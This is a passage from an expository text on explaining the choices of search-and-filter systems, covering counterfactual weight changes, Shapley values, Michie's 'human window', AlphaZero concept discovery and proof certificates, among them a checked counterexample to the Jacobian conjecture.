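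The method also works only when the conditions force the answer. Newspaper puzzles have one solution that people can reach without guessing, but 90,000 warehouse sites passed every filter in the original search, so site A can't be deduced from the filters. For problems that need search, Bogaerts and colleagues can explain only the deductions made at a single point in the search.

### The smallest change that would alter the choice

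When many candidates pass the filters, an explanation has to cover how the scorer ranked them. Researchers have studied this less. The review by Nunes and Jannach covers 217 studies but deliberately excludes systems that compute a single mathematically optimal answer. In constraint programming, most work on explanation has dealt with conflicts.

Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR*, proposed using inverse optimisation to fill this gap. Ordinary optimisation starts with the weights and finds the best candidate. Inverse optimisation starts with a candidate and finds the smallest change to the weights that would make it the best. Korikov and Beck (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Inverse Constraint Programming*, extended the idea to questions about several parts of a decision at once. Adapted to a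 system that returns the highest score, the problem is to

minimise |w′₁ − w₁| + … + |w′ₙ − wₙ|

subject to: max s(x, w′) over x in P = max s(x, w′) over x in X.

The present weights are w, the changed weights are w′, and s(x, w′) is the score of candidate x under w′. X is the set of candidates that pass the filters, and P is the set of those that would satisfy the user. The first line keeps the change in weights small, and the second requires at least one candidate in P to score as high as any in X.

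Suppose a planner asks why the retailer chose site A and not site B. With the points that each site has for cost, drive and flood, B scores at least as well as A when

45w′₁ + 60w′₂ + 80w′₃ ≥ 40w′₁ + 70w′₂ + 80w′₃,

which simplifies to w′₁ ≥ 2w′₂. Cost must count at least twice as much as the drive, and the present weights of 0.5 and 0.3 fall just short of that. If the weights must still add up to 1, the smallest change moves one thirtieth of the total from drive to cost, which gives weights of about 0.533, 0.267 and 0.2. The two sites then tie at 56.0, and any further shift in that direction puts B ahead of A.

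That calculation compares only two sites, but B has to beat all the others too. Korikov and Beck's program therefore finds the smallest change to the weights that brings B level with its known rivals, then reruns the search with the new weights. If the search finds a better candidate than B, the program adds it to the list of rivals and repeats both steps. Otherwise, the explanation is complete.

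Suppose the rerun finds site D, which costs $5.4 million, with an average drive of 35 km and the same flood risk. D scored only 56.0 under the old weights but scores 56.4 under the new ones. Site B can match D only if cost counts at most about 1.83 times as much as the drive, and it can match A only if cost counts at least twice as much. As long as cost or drive counts at all, no weights meet both conditions. B is a compromise between A, which has a shorter drive, and D, which is cheaper, and at least one of them always scores higher than B.

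Korikov and Beck met this problem often. In one experiment, they asked why a machine had not processed certain jobs at other times. Of 20 questions about two jobs out of five, 19 had an answer, but only 4 of 20 questions about eight jobs out of ten did. For the other 16, the solver proved that no permitted change to the weights would work. Korikov and Beck consider such a result unhelpful to users, but it would be quite useful in the warehouse case, because the planner would learn that arguing about the weights can't help site B.

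Their method did better on a packing problem, in which a program chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. With up to 40 items, the best version answered all 180 test questions within the five-minute limit.

A user may also care about only part of a decision. In Korikov and Beck's delivery example, a client asks why order A won't arrive in two days and order B in five. The program first finds the best complete schedule that includes those dates, and then finds the priorities that would make it the best schedule overall. The answer might be that the client could pay $50 to raise order A's priority and $30 to raise order B's. This two-step method is exact when the priorities of the orders in question are the only ones that can change. Every schedule that satisfies the client has the same dates for those orders, so changing their priorities affects all of these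 schedules equally and doesn't alter which of them is best. The restriction also keeps other clients' orders out of the explanation.

### Changing a filter instead of a weight

Korikov and Beck's method can't help the owner of site C, because it changes only the weights, which reorder the candidates that passed the filters, and C failed one. Changing a filter also changes which candidates are ranked. If the retailer raised the flood limit from 1% to 1.1%, site C would pass, but so would every other plot with a flood risk between those figures that met the other limits, and one of them might rank above C.

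With a list of a million plots, a computer can rerun the search with the new limit. This becomes much harder when the candidates are combinations, such as sets of depots or delivery schedules. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025) proved that finding a counterfactual explanation belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than the original optimisation, even if only one condition can change. Their methods found the smallest changes for packing problems with up to 40 items, but this could take a few hours.

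Counterfactual explanations can be weak or strong. A weak one describes a change that would put the user's preferred candidate among the best, while a strong one describes a change after which every best candidate would be of the kind the user wanted. Suppose a planner prefers site B, but the system returned site A. Weights that make the two sites tie for first place are a weak explanation, because the system could still return A. A planner who promised B's owner a sale based on those weights might have to withdraw the promise.

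Conflicts can also explain why a candidate was filtered out. If the retailer adds "the answer must be site C" to the original filters, no candidate passes, and the smallest conflict contains that requirement and the flood limit. *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* (2022) uses this connection to look for the largest set of conditions that can stay in place. The explanation is the set of conditions that must be dropped. For a plot that cost too much and flooded too often, this would show both failures, whereas the original record includes only the filter that ran first.

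### Dividing a score into parts

Some users want to know where a score came from. This is easy to explain when the score is a weighted sum, because each quality adds its points multiplied by its weight.

| | Cost | Drive | Flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 20.0 | 21.0 | 16.0 | 57.0 |
| Site B | 22.5 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 56.5 |
| A's lead | −2.5 | +3.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 |

Even here, a factor can add a lot to a candidate's score without explaining its rank. Flood safety, for example, accounts for more than a quarter of A's points but none of its lead over B.

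A learned model's score doesn't divide as neatly, because the effect of one quality can depend on another. Suppose the retailer trains a model on the profits of its past warehouses. The model gives a typical site 40 points, a cheap but otherwise typical site 50, an otherwise typical site with a short drive 45, and a site with both advantages 75. Together the advantages add 35 points, but each one's share depends on which is counted first. Cost adds 10 points and the drive 25 if cost is counted first, but cost adds 30 and the drive 5 if the drive is counted first.

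One solution is to average over all possible orders. This gives 20 points to cost and 15 to the drive, which add up to 35, as they should. These averages are called Shapley values, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, and they are the basis of SHAP, a widely used explanation method. *Explainable Information Retrieval in the Audit Domain* (Frummet, Slany and colleagues, 2025) lists SHAP as one of the best-known ways to explain single decisions, along with LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near the case in question.

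Shapley values are easy to mistake for predictions. If the site were no longer cheap, its score would fall by 30 points, from 75 to 45, but a reader who learns that low cost contributed 20 points may expect it to fall by only 20. A Shapley value also depends on what someone chooses to count as a typical site.

IBM's question-answering system Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, gave an early version of such a breakdown. Watson generated many possible answers and scored the evidence for each with a large number of separate programs. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes "evidence profiles" that grouped these scores under headings such as location, popularity and the reliability of sources. One question asked which country shares Chile's longest land border. Bolivia scored well on popularity because news reports often mentioned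 its border dispute with Chile. Argentina, the correct answer, scored better on location, supporting passages and reliable sources. The profile shows that Watson did not simply choose the country mentioned most in the news. But people chose the headings, and the location score doesn't show which facts about the border produced it.

For systems that rank documents, researchers have also tried to explain the whole list at once. *Explain Like I am BM25* (2023), cited by Frummet and colleagues, takes a neural network's ranking and looks for keywords that would make an ordinary keyword search return a similar one. The keywords then give users a rough account of what the network ranks highly. The warehouse equivalent would be a simple weighted formula that puts nearly the same sites at the top as the learned model does. If the match is close, the formula is a useful summary, but the model may have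 produced its order in a different way, and the two may rank the next set of sites differently.

### A substructure behind an antibiotic score

Drug discovery is a rare case where researchers could test such an explanation in the laboratory. Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, looked for compounds that kill *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of drug-resistant infections. They measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium from growing and how toxic they were to human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to predict the activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 compounds, according to the review *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*.

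A chemist could not have learned from a high score alone what the promising compounds had in common, so Wong and colleagues looked for a "rationale" in each one, a part of the molecule that scores highly by itself. Their program used Monte Carlo tree search, starting from the whole molecule and cutting away atoms and bonds to find a small piece that the network still rated as active. The deletion algorithm similarly removes conditions that are not needed to produce the conflict.

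Wong and colleagues used the rationales to sort the compounds into structural classes. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that active ones were more common in the classes identified from the rationales. Two compounds from one class also reduced drug-resistant infections in mice. The rationales had therefore identified structures linked to activity against real bacteria as well as to the network's scores. These results are better evidence for the explanation than a survey of whether chemists found it convincing.

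A rationale identifies the part of a molecule that the network responds to. It did not explain how these compounds work, because the network had no data on what that part does inside a cell. The researchers worked out the mechanism separately. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong reports "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, a gradient across the bacterial membrane that the cell needs to produce energy, without substantial damage to human membranes.

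Other researchers have continued to combine prediction with a search for the parts of the molecule responsible. The same review describes MFAGCN, a neural network that uses three standard chemical fingerprints and the molecule's structure. It helps chemists identify which functional groups affect antibacterial performance. Functional groups are the small clusters of atoms that give a molecule much of its chemical behaviour.

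### Whether the deciding condition was a good one

The owner of site C can learn from these methods that the flood limit alone excluded the site, but may also want to know why the limit is 1%. An insurer might have required it, or someone might have chosen it because it is a round number. A minimal unsatisfiable subset lists the condition the same way in either case.

Korikov and Beck acknowledge that a counterfactual explanation is only useful if the quantities that change mean something to the user. Otherwise the user needs to know why the system uses those quantities and where their values came from, which raises questions of fairness as well as mathematics. Some people also have a legal claim to such an account. Even a meaningful quantity may be beyond the user's control. In an example from Engelhardt and colleagues, officials can check, but not act on, the explanation that their region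 would have received an emergency depot if its population were 5% higher and the journey to another region 3% shorter.

These explanations can still help people find a bad condition. If moving one thirtieth of the weight from drive to cost would put B ahead of A, the staff have good reason to discuss the weights before they spend $7.2 million. Bogaerts and colleagues suggest a similar use in staff rosters, where the program may not know about personal matters that are hard to write down as rules. An expert who sees an unwelcome result could ask which conditions led to it and correct them. Their tests on logic puzzles can't show how well this would work, because a puzzle's solver has to accept the rules as given.

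## The view that choices must be put into human concepts

A flood limit or a cost weight can explain a choice because people already know what flooding and cost are. Many search-and-filter systems do not use such familiar quantities, so a faithful explanation of their choices may mean nothing to the person who asked. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, believed engineers should prevent this by building important systems so that people can follow them in human concepts, such as a threat, a goal or a plan.

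### The Toronto endgame

Michie's main example came from a computing conference in Toronto in 1977. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had worked out every position of the chess ending with king and queen against king and rook. His program stored the best move for each position, leaving out symmetrical cases, in a table of about four million entries. A program can build such a table by working backwards from the final positions. The table holds the results of an exhaustive search, so playing from it takes only one look-up per move.

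The side with the queen can win from all but a few special starting positions, and chess masters can ordinarily do so against any human opponent. At Toronto, two International Masters, former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and Canadian champion Lawrence Day, tried to win against the table's defence. They failed in many attempts, according to Michie's account, quoted in van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. The masters then wanted to ask what the key ideas behind the defence were, but Thompson couldn't say and the program contained none.

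This case poses a problem for the view that the record of the search is the explanation. The table was complete, and anyone could look up any position in it. But the masters wanted a description that covered many positions at once, such as Michie's example that White must now drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. Michie called the missing part a "conceptual interface".

### The human window

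A program for this ending could store only the rules of chess, with no table, and find each move by searching to the end of the game. Van Emden and Vellino treat the table and the full search as extremes and describe two designs between them.

| Design | Memory | Computation | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of positions and moves | Most | Least | No | Yes |
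| Rules that link classes of positions to moves | Moderate | Moderate | Yes, if the classes make sense to a player | Yes |
| Rules that link classes of positions to subgames, with a short search in each | Moderate | Moderate | Yes | Yes |
| Search of the whole game | Least | Most | Yes | No |

A person could use the table if someone printed it like a telephone directory, but an entry doesn't show how its move helps to win. The full search follows short rules that are easy to check, but nobody can keep so many layers of moves and countermoves in mind. Michie's "human window" is the range of designs that a person can both understand and carry out.

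Engineers can reach the window from either end. If they start with the table, they collect all the positions in which a certain move is best and use a learning program to look for features those positions share. One rule based on these features can then replace many table entries.

When the design starts with the search, a chess expert divides the ending into subgames. The goal of the first might be to drive the enemy king to the edge, the second to win the rook, and the third to give checkmate. The program then searches only as far as the goal of the current subgame. This greatly reduces the search because the number of possible lines grows exponentially with depth. With ten legal moves at each turn, one search 12 turns deep covers a trillion lines, while three searches of four turns each cover 30,000 in total.

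The subgames also make the program's moves easier to explain. "This move drives the king to the edge" is a faithful explanation because the program chose the move to reach that goal.

Van Emden and Vellino add an argument about computing resources. They plot every possible program for the task by the memory and processor time it needs, and ignore any program that another beats on both. The remaining programs form a trade-off frontier, where a program that uses less time needs more memory.

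On logarithmic scales this frontier bends towards zero, because returns diminish at both ends. A search runs faster if it stores results for later use, a technique Michie invented, but each further increase in storage saves less time. Compression makes a table smaller, but each further reduction takes more work to unpack.

Computers of a given price also have a frontier, since a buyer can spend the money on speed or on memory, but this frontier bends the other way. As the price rises from zero, the two curves first touch near the middle designs. The cheapest computer that can play the ending would therefore run one of these middle designs, so van Emden and Vellino conclude that introducing meaningful concepts "saves dollars".

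This argument has two weaknesses. Van Emden and Vellino acknowledge that it needs an idealised market, because even the cheapest real computers can hold the whole table. A program can also balance memory and time without using any concept that a player would recognise, for example by storing some of its search results or compressing the table.

Michie himself did not expect the pursuit of efficiency to lead engineers into the human window. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) wrote that engineers would have to reverse their usual approach and aim for clarity to people instead of the most efficient use of machinery. They warned that systems outside the window would become impossible to control, which could cause a major crisis in a nuclear power station or a military warning system. Michie also pointed to the Hoogovens steel mill, where operators could not understand what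 the computer was doing.

### Search versus design

Thompson's table already existed when the masters asked for its ideas. In *Search versus design* (2020), Alex Flint argued that engineers should not leave explanation until after the artifact exists. He used "search" to mean much the same process that a search-and-filter system follows, with artifacts such as programs as the candidates. In design, an engineer builds the artifact and a story about it together.

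Flint calls a story about an artifact helpful if it is both simple and accurate. A simple story is easy for people to understand. An accurate one doesn't lead to harm or surprise when people treat the artifact as if it were that simple. For example, a programmer can rely on the story that a database is tables with rows, even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the database, including where the computer keeps each piece of data.

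According to Flint, designers alternate between constructing something that works and dividing it into parts that each have a helpful story. The parts of a car have such stories, and so do the parts of its engine. Search only constructs, because trial and error works just as well on a tangled artifact as on a clear one. Flint adds that tangled artifacts vastly outnumber clear ones, just as most possible valid Python programs would be unreadable. A search that doesn't favour clarity will therefore usually return something unclear.

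Flint's main example is sorting whole numbers from smallest to largest, in a setting where one mistake would kill people. An engineer could train a neural network to do this and test it on many lists without finding an error. But the tests would only cover lists up to some length and numbers up to some size, and the engineer would have no assurance about anything beyond them. Before trusting the network, Flint would want to take it apart and understand each piece.

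An ordinary sorting program can have an explanation that covers every case. One such program takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each in its place among those already sorted. After every step, the numbers handled so far are in order, so the whole list is in order at the end, however long it is.

One reader of the essay objected in the comments that they would trust a well-tested network over a person to sort lists, provided the lists resembled those in the tests. The reader thought it better still to build a system in which one wrong output isn't a catastrophe. Flint conceded that his requirement was unrealistic, but replied that advanced AI systems would have to meet some safety conditions at every step. Another reader pointed out that a formal proof can establish that a program sorts correctly even if nobody understands the program.

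Other readers questioned the contrast. People bred plants and animals for thousands of years with very little design, and drug development still relies heavily on search. Evolution, also a kind of search, produces bodies with distinct parts. Flint answered that distinct parts are not enough without stories about them. Trees have distinct parts, but after centuries of work, scientists are still learning how they work.

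Perhaps the most important objection concerned searching for an artifact and its story together. One reader argued that this might be no safer, since the story would still not be the reason the artifact worked. Flint agreed that such a search would fail, because a search algorithm has no basis for judging whether a story is true. If it scored stories by how convincing people found them, it would favour convincing stories whether or not they were true.

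Flint proposed automating design instead, so that a machine would build an artifact piece by piece along with its story. He presented this as a call for research and acknowledged that nobody knew how to do it.

### Knowledge that improves a person's performance

Even a simple and accurate description may not help anyone do the task, so Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, wanted machine learning to produce information that was intelligible to the user. This was in addition to the usual aims of making information more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper or faster to deliver. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, worked on ways for machines to develop human concepts from examples, and chess endgames were among their subjects.

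Michie later proposed judging intelligibility by people's performance. His standard for ultra-strong machine learning requires a program to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who study the same examples on their own. This test is more demanding than asking people whether they understood, as the transit survey did.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues applied the test in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), using a program that learns logical rules from examples. Participants could not work out a relational concept from the examples alone, but could apply it correctly once they had the program's definition. Some concepts may therefore be hard for people to discover but easy to use.

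Later work by Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021), showed that such teaching can also do harm. They gave people machine-learned rules for simple two-player games. Rules within certain limits on complexity improved people's play, but people given rules outside those limits played worse than those who had learned without help. Both studies used small problems with rules that fit on a page, so they do not show whether a strong chess program can teach people anything.

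### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's internal numbers, although the network had never seen a human game. Part of what it learned can therefore be put into terms players already use.

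Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and that human players did not have but could learn.

When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of the same length, v. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present in the position.

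To find v, they compare two lines of play from AlphaZero's search tree: the one it preferred and a worse one. Something in the preferred line presumably makes it better. They therefore look for the v that will

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to: v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ₜ from the worse one. The first line sets most entries of v to zero, which keeps the concept small. The second requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the preferred line. (A v made up entirely of zeros would meet the condition as written, so a working version needs a minimum gap.)

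Some good plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and the inequality is reversed for these plans. Schut and colleagues discarded a pair if the search rated its two lines about equally, because the choice between them might have been arbitrary. They also added worse lines that branched off one or more moves later, to reduce the noise in v.

They then filtered the results for teachability. For each v, they collected "prototypes", positions where AlphaZero's preferred line also satisfies the inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

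Students improved much more with the prototypes. After fifty rounds of training on a small set, a student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

Schut and colleagues filtered the concepts for novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. They ran positions from both sets of games through the network and tried to rebuild each concept's vector v from the main patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts and left fewer than 2% of the original ones.

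There is some evidence that the two sets of games differ. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human games in 7,857. In another, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. These gaps are only about 5% and 3%, and Schut and colleagues describe the number of directions as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts.

The whole procedure is itself a search with filters, and the concepts that survive it come without a description in words.

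### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept, so the players had to learn from the examples.

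| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(Schut and colleagues print the last gain as 6 points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16.) Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, scored the same on three and did worse on two.

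These results are encouraging, but they come from four people and about a hundred answers. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts once, the standard error for eight gains, three ties and two losses is at least 0.3. The gain would still be larger than chance would usually produce, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

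The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The players may have improved because they had warmed up, or because the first puzzles taught them to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas. Between the two tests, a second group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers made this comparison with the student networks, but not with the grandmasters.

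The network results also support making that comparison, because student networks trained on one concept's prototypes improved on random positions too. The grandmasters may likewise have learned something general about AlphaZero's style rather than the concept the researchers had selected. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's own choice, so the scores measure agreement with the program.

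One of the puzzles shows how much people could put into words. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour leaves Black's king weaker because the pawn has advanced. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas without the pawn advance White would be lost after the same sacrifice.

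That is a good explanation of a single move, and a chess player can check it. The explanation of the concept that is supposed to connect this puzzle with others is weaker. Schut and colleagues write that the concept seems to involve using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description would fit a large share of good chess. They acknowledge that it may not fully capture the concept, and that what the examples have in common may not be clear.

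But the grandmaster who trained on this concept solved none of four puzzles before training and two of four afterwards. If that gain was real, it meets much of Michie's demand that machine knowledge should improve a person's performance. It doesn't provide the conceptual interface he wanted, because a player who has learned a pattern from examples may choose better moves and still be unable to tell a student why.

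### Concepts in other chess networks

Much of the more recent work uses sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to express a larger network's internal numbers as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing, such as the location of a chess piece. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reviews this work, which has recovered the positions of pieces with high accuracy and also revealed tactical concepts.

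*Playing Dumb* (2026) applies the method to Maia-2, a network that imitates human chess players at different levels of skill. A sparse autoencoder can reproduce a network's numbers well without capturing anything about chess, so the researchers also checked its features against 93 labelled chess concepts. For each concept, they looked for the feature that best separated positions with the concept from positions without it. They then steered the network by changing features linked to concepts to influence its play. This is a stronger test than matching labels because it can show whether a feature affects the moves.

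A label that fits in familiar positions can also fail in unfamiliar ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, a version in which the back-row pieces start in shuffled positions. The researchers had experts mark six basic concepts in 240 Chess960 positions. If the network represents a concept in general, signs of it should remain when memorised openings don't help.

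Methods that rely on labels can only find concepts that players have already named. If a feature matches none of the 93 labels, it may be noise, or it may be the kind of new concept that Schut and colleagues were looking for. Both networks also choose moves without searching a tree, so labels for their features would not explain a search.

### Choices without a short description

Some good choices may have no description that a person could learn. In a board game, the best move can depend on the exact placement of every piece, and a full account of such moves might be a list of exceptions almost as long as a table of the best move in every position.

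A counting argument makes this plausible. Suppose a table gives one of two moves for each of 1,000 positions, so that storing it takes 1,000 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such tables, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 990 bits. Fewer than one table in a thousand can therefore have a description that saves more than ten bits, which means that nearly all possible tables have no pattern that would make them much shorter to describe.

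Unlike a random table, Thompson's has a short description. The rules of chess and an instruction to search to the end fit on a few pages and produce all four million entries. But this description takes far too much calculation to use at the board, so it fails one of Michie's two conditions, that a description inside the human window must be practical as well as understandable. Van Emden and Vellino report that a program built from subgames runs quickly on an inexpensive laptop, which suggests that this ending does have a description that meets both conditions, though nobody has one for chess as a whole.

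What counts as short also depends on the person. Flint proposes measuring a description in terms of the concepts that someone already has, so a grandmaster needs fewer words than a beginner, and learning a new concept can make a long explanation short. The objection may therefore hold for one person or generation of players but not another. It is reasonable to hope that learning new concepts will overcome it, but the AlphaZero study supports this only weakly, because the researchers could not describe their best example in words that distinguished it from ordinary good play.

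People can also settle for a slightly worse choice that they can explain. Flint discusses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that most opaque models have a readable replacement that is about as accurate. A limited set of data usually leaves many models almost tied for best, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Candidates can be nearly tied too. Site A beat site B by half a point, so the retailer would lose little by choosing whichever it could better justify. Likewise, the player with the queen needs a method that wins, even if it isn't the fastest.

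This compromise fails when only one candidate will do, as in a chess position with a single winning move. It can also fail unnoticed when a simple description stands in for a complicated system. Flint cites Wu and colleagues, who trained neural networks for medical diagnosis so that a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, could imitate them. On one task, the tree agreed with the network in about 85–90% of cases and gave the opposite answer in the rest, where a doctor would most want an explanation. Keeping a language model's reasoning readable can involve a similar trade-off.

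How much quality is worth giving up depends on why people need the concepts. Michie was thinking of operators who must decide, while a system is running, whether to step in. They need to know what goal the system is pursuing, and that may justify making it slightly less efficient. Someone who uses a neural network to sort a single list has a much easier task, because they can check that the numbers are in order and that none are missing without knowing how the network works.

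## The view that an answer that passes a check needs no reasons

Anyone can check a sorted list by confirming that the numbers are in order and that none has been lost or added. A list that passes is correct, no matter who or what sorted it. Some philosophers and engineers argue that people likewise don't need reasons for a search-and-filter system's answer if it passes a sound check, because the check justifies the answer regardless of how the system found it.

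### Discovery and justification

This view draws on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction, in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), between how someone arrives at an idea (the "context of discovery") and the grounds for accepting it (the "context of justification"). If a mathematician thinks of a theorem in a dream, the dream is neither part of the proof nor an objection to the theorem.

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) applies the distinction to neural networks. Duede argues that a network's opacity is a problem if scientists treat its output as a finding, because the grounds for the finding lie inside the network, where nobody can assess them. The opacity doesn't matter if the output only suggests where to look.

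One of Duede's two cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic number called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. They then found that three of the measurements accounted for most of this success, combined them into a new quantity called the slope, and conjectured a formula that linked it to the signature. Their first formula failed on specially constructed knots. The one they finally proved holds for every knot K of a large class called hyperbolic knots:

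|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) / inj(K)³.

Here σ is the signature, c is a constant, vol is the volume of the curved space around the knot, and inj measures the narrowest part of that space. The proof doesn't refer to the network, so a reader can accept the theorem without knowing that the network existed.

The other case, about earthquakes, supports Duede less clearly. A network scored 0.85 at predicting where aftershocks would occur, while existing theory scored 0.583 and guessing would score 0.5. Researchers then found three known physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. According to Duede, the improved theory is justified by its own physics and predictions. But Mignan and Broccardo showed in 2019 that a formula with only two adjustable parameters predicted aftershocks as well as the network. The network was therefore not needed to justify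 the theory, as Duede argues, but its opacity had also hidden how simple the pattern was.

In a search-and-filter system, the generator produces possible answers but does not justify them. The filters and the scorer can justify an answer only if they test what people want from it. AlphaCode's filter ran each program on a few worked examples, and many wrong programs passed. In the antibiotic search, the network's scores only suggested compounds, and laboratory tests then showed which ones stopped the bacteria.

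### Certificates

The view is most convincing when an answer comes with a certificate, which others can use to check the answer without repeating the search. Someone testing whether 8,051 is prime by dividing it by each prime in turn would find no exact divisor until the 23rd prime, 83. But anyone told that 8,051 = 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply the factors in a fraction of a second, while finding them may take an enormous amount of computing time.

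Certifying that no answer exists is harder. A solver that finds no valid schedule can't produce a single object as proof, but it can write a proof log, which is a list of deductions ending in a contradiction. Each deduction follows by a simple rule from the conditions and the earlier lines.

For example, suppose a retailer may open a northern depot, a southern depot or both, under four rules. At least one must open, the southern one can't open without the northern one, the northern one can't open without the southern one, and the budget doesn't cover both. The first two rules imply that the northern depot must open. The last two imply that it can't. A checker can confirm these two steps without knowing which combinations the solver tried.

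Proof logs can be far too long for anyone to read. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) used a solver to study whether every whole number up to some limit can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. This is possible up to 7,824, and the colouring itself is the certificate. It is impossible up to 7,825, and the proof log took up about 200 terabytes. Checking such a log may take almost as long as the original search, but the checker is a much simpler program than the solver, so people can inspect it more easily.

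Proof assistants such as Lean apply the same idea to mathematics in general. A mathematician or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks every step. This is especially useful when a language model writes the proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard warns in Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that such models tend to fill gaps in an argument with plausible text, but Lean rejects any proof with a gap.

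### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample, found with the AI model Claude Fable, to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn the coordinates of one point into those of another. A number called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If it isn't zero at a point, the map can be reversed in a small enough region around that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map reverses the whole map. In one dimension this is easy to prove, because a polynomial with a constant non-zero slope is a straight line.

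The counterexample is a map in three dimensions. With u = 1 + xy and v = 4 + 3xy, it is

F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²uv, y + 3xu²z + 3xy²v, 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

It sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same destination, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the first point, u is 1 and only the term u³z is left, which gives −1/4. For the second, xy = −3/2, so u and v are both −1/2, and the three coordinates are

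- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4;
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0;
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Someone who knows only the destination can't tell which point the map started from, so F has no inverse.

The last step of the check is to show that the determinant is constant. This takes nine derivatives and some long but routine algebra, in which every term containing x, y or z cancels and leaves −2. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, wrote out all nine derivatives in the proof assistant Isabelle and confirmed the result. They also extended the counterexample to every higher dimension, but the two-dimensional case is still open. Roytburg reports that others had already checked the map in Lean by the time Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

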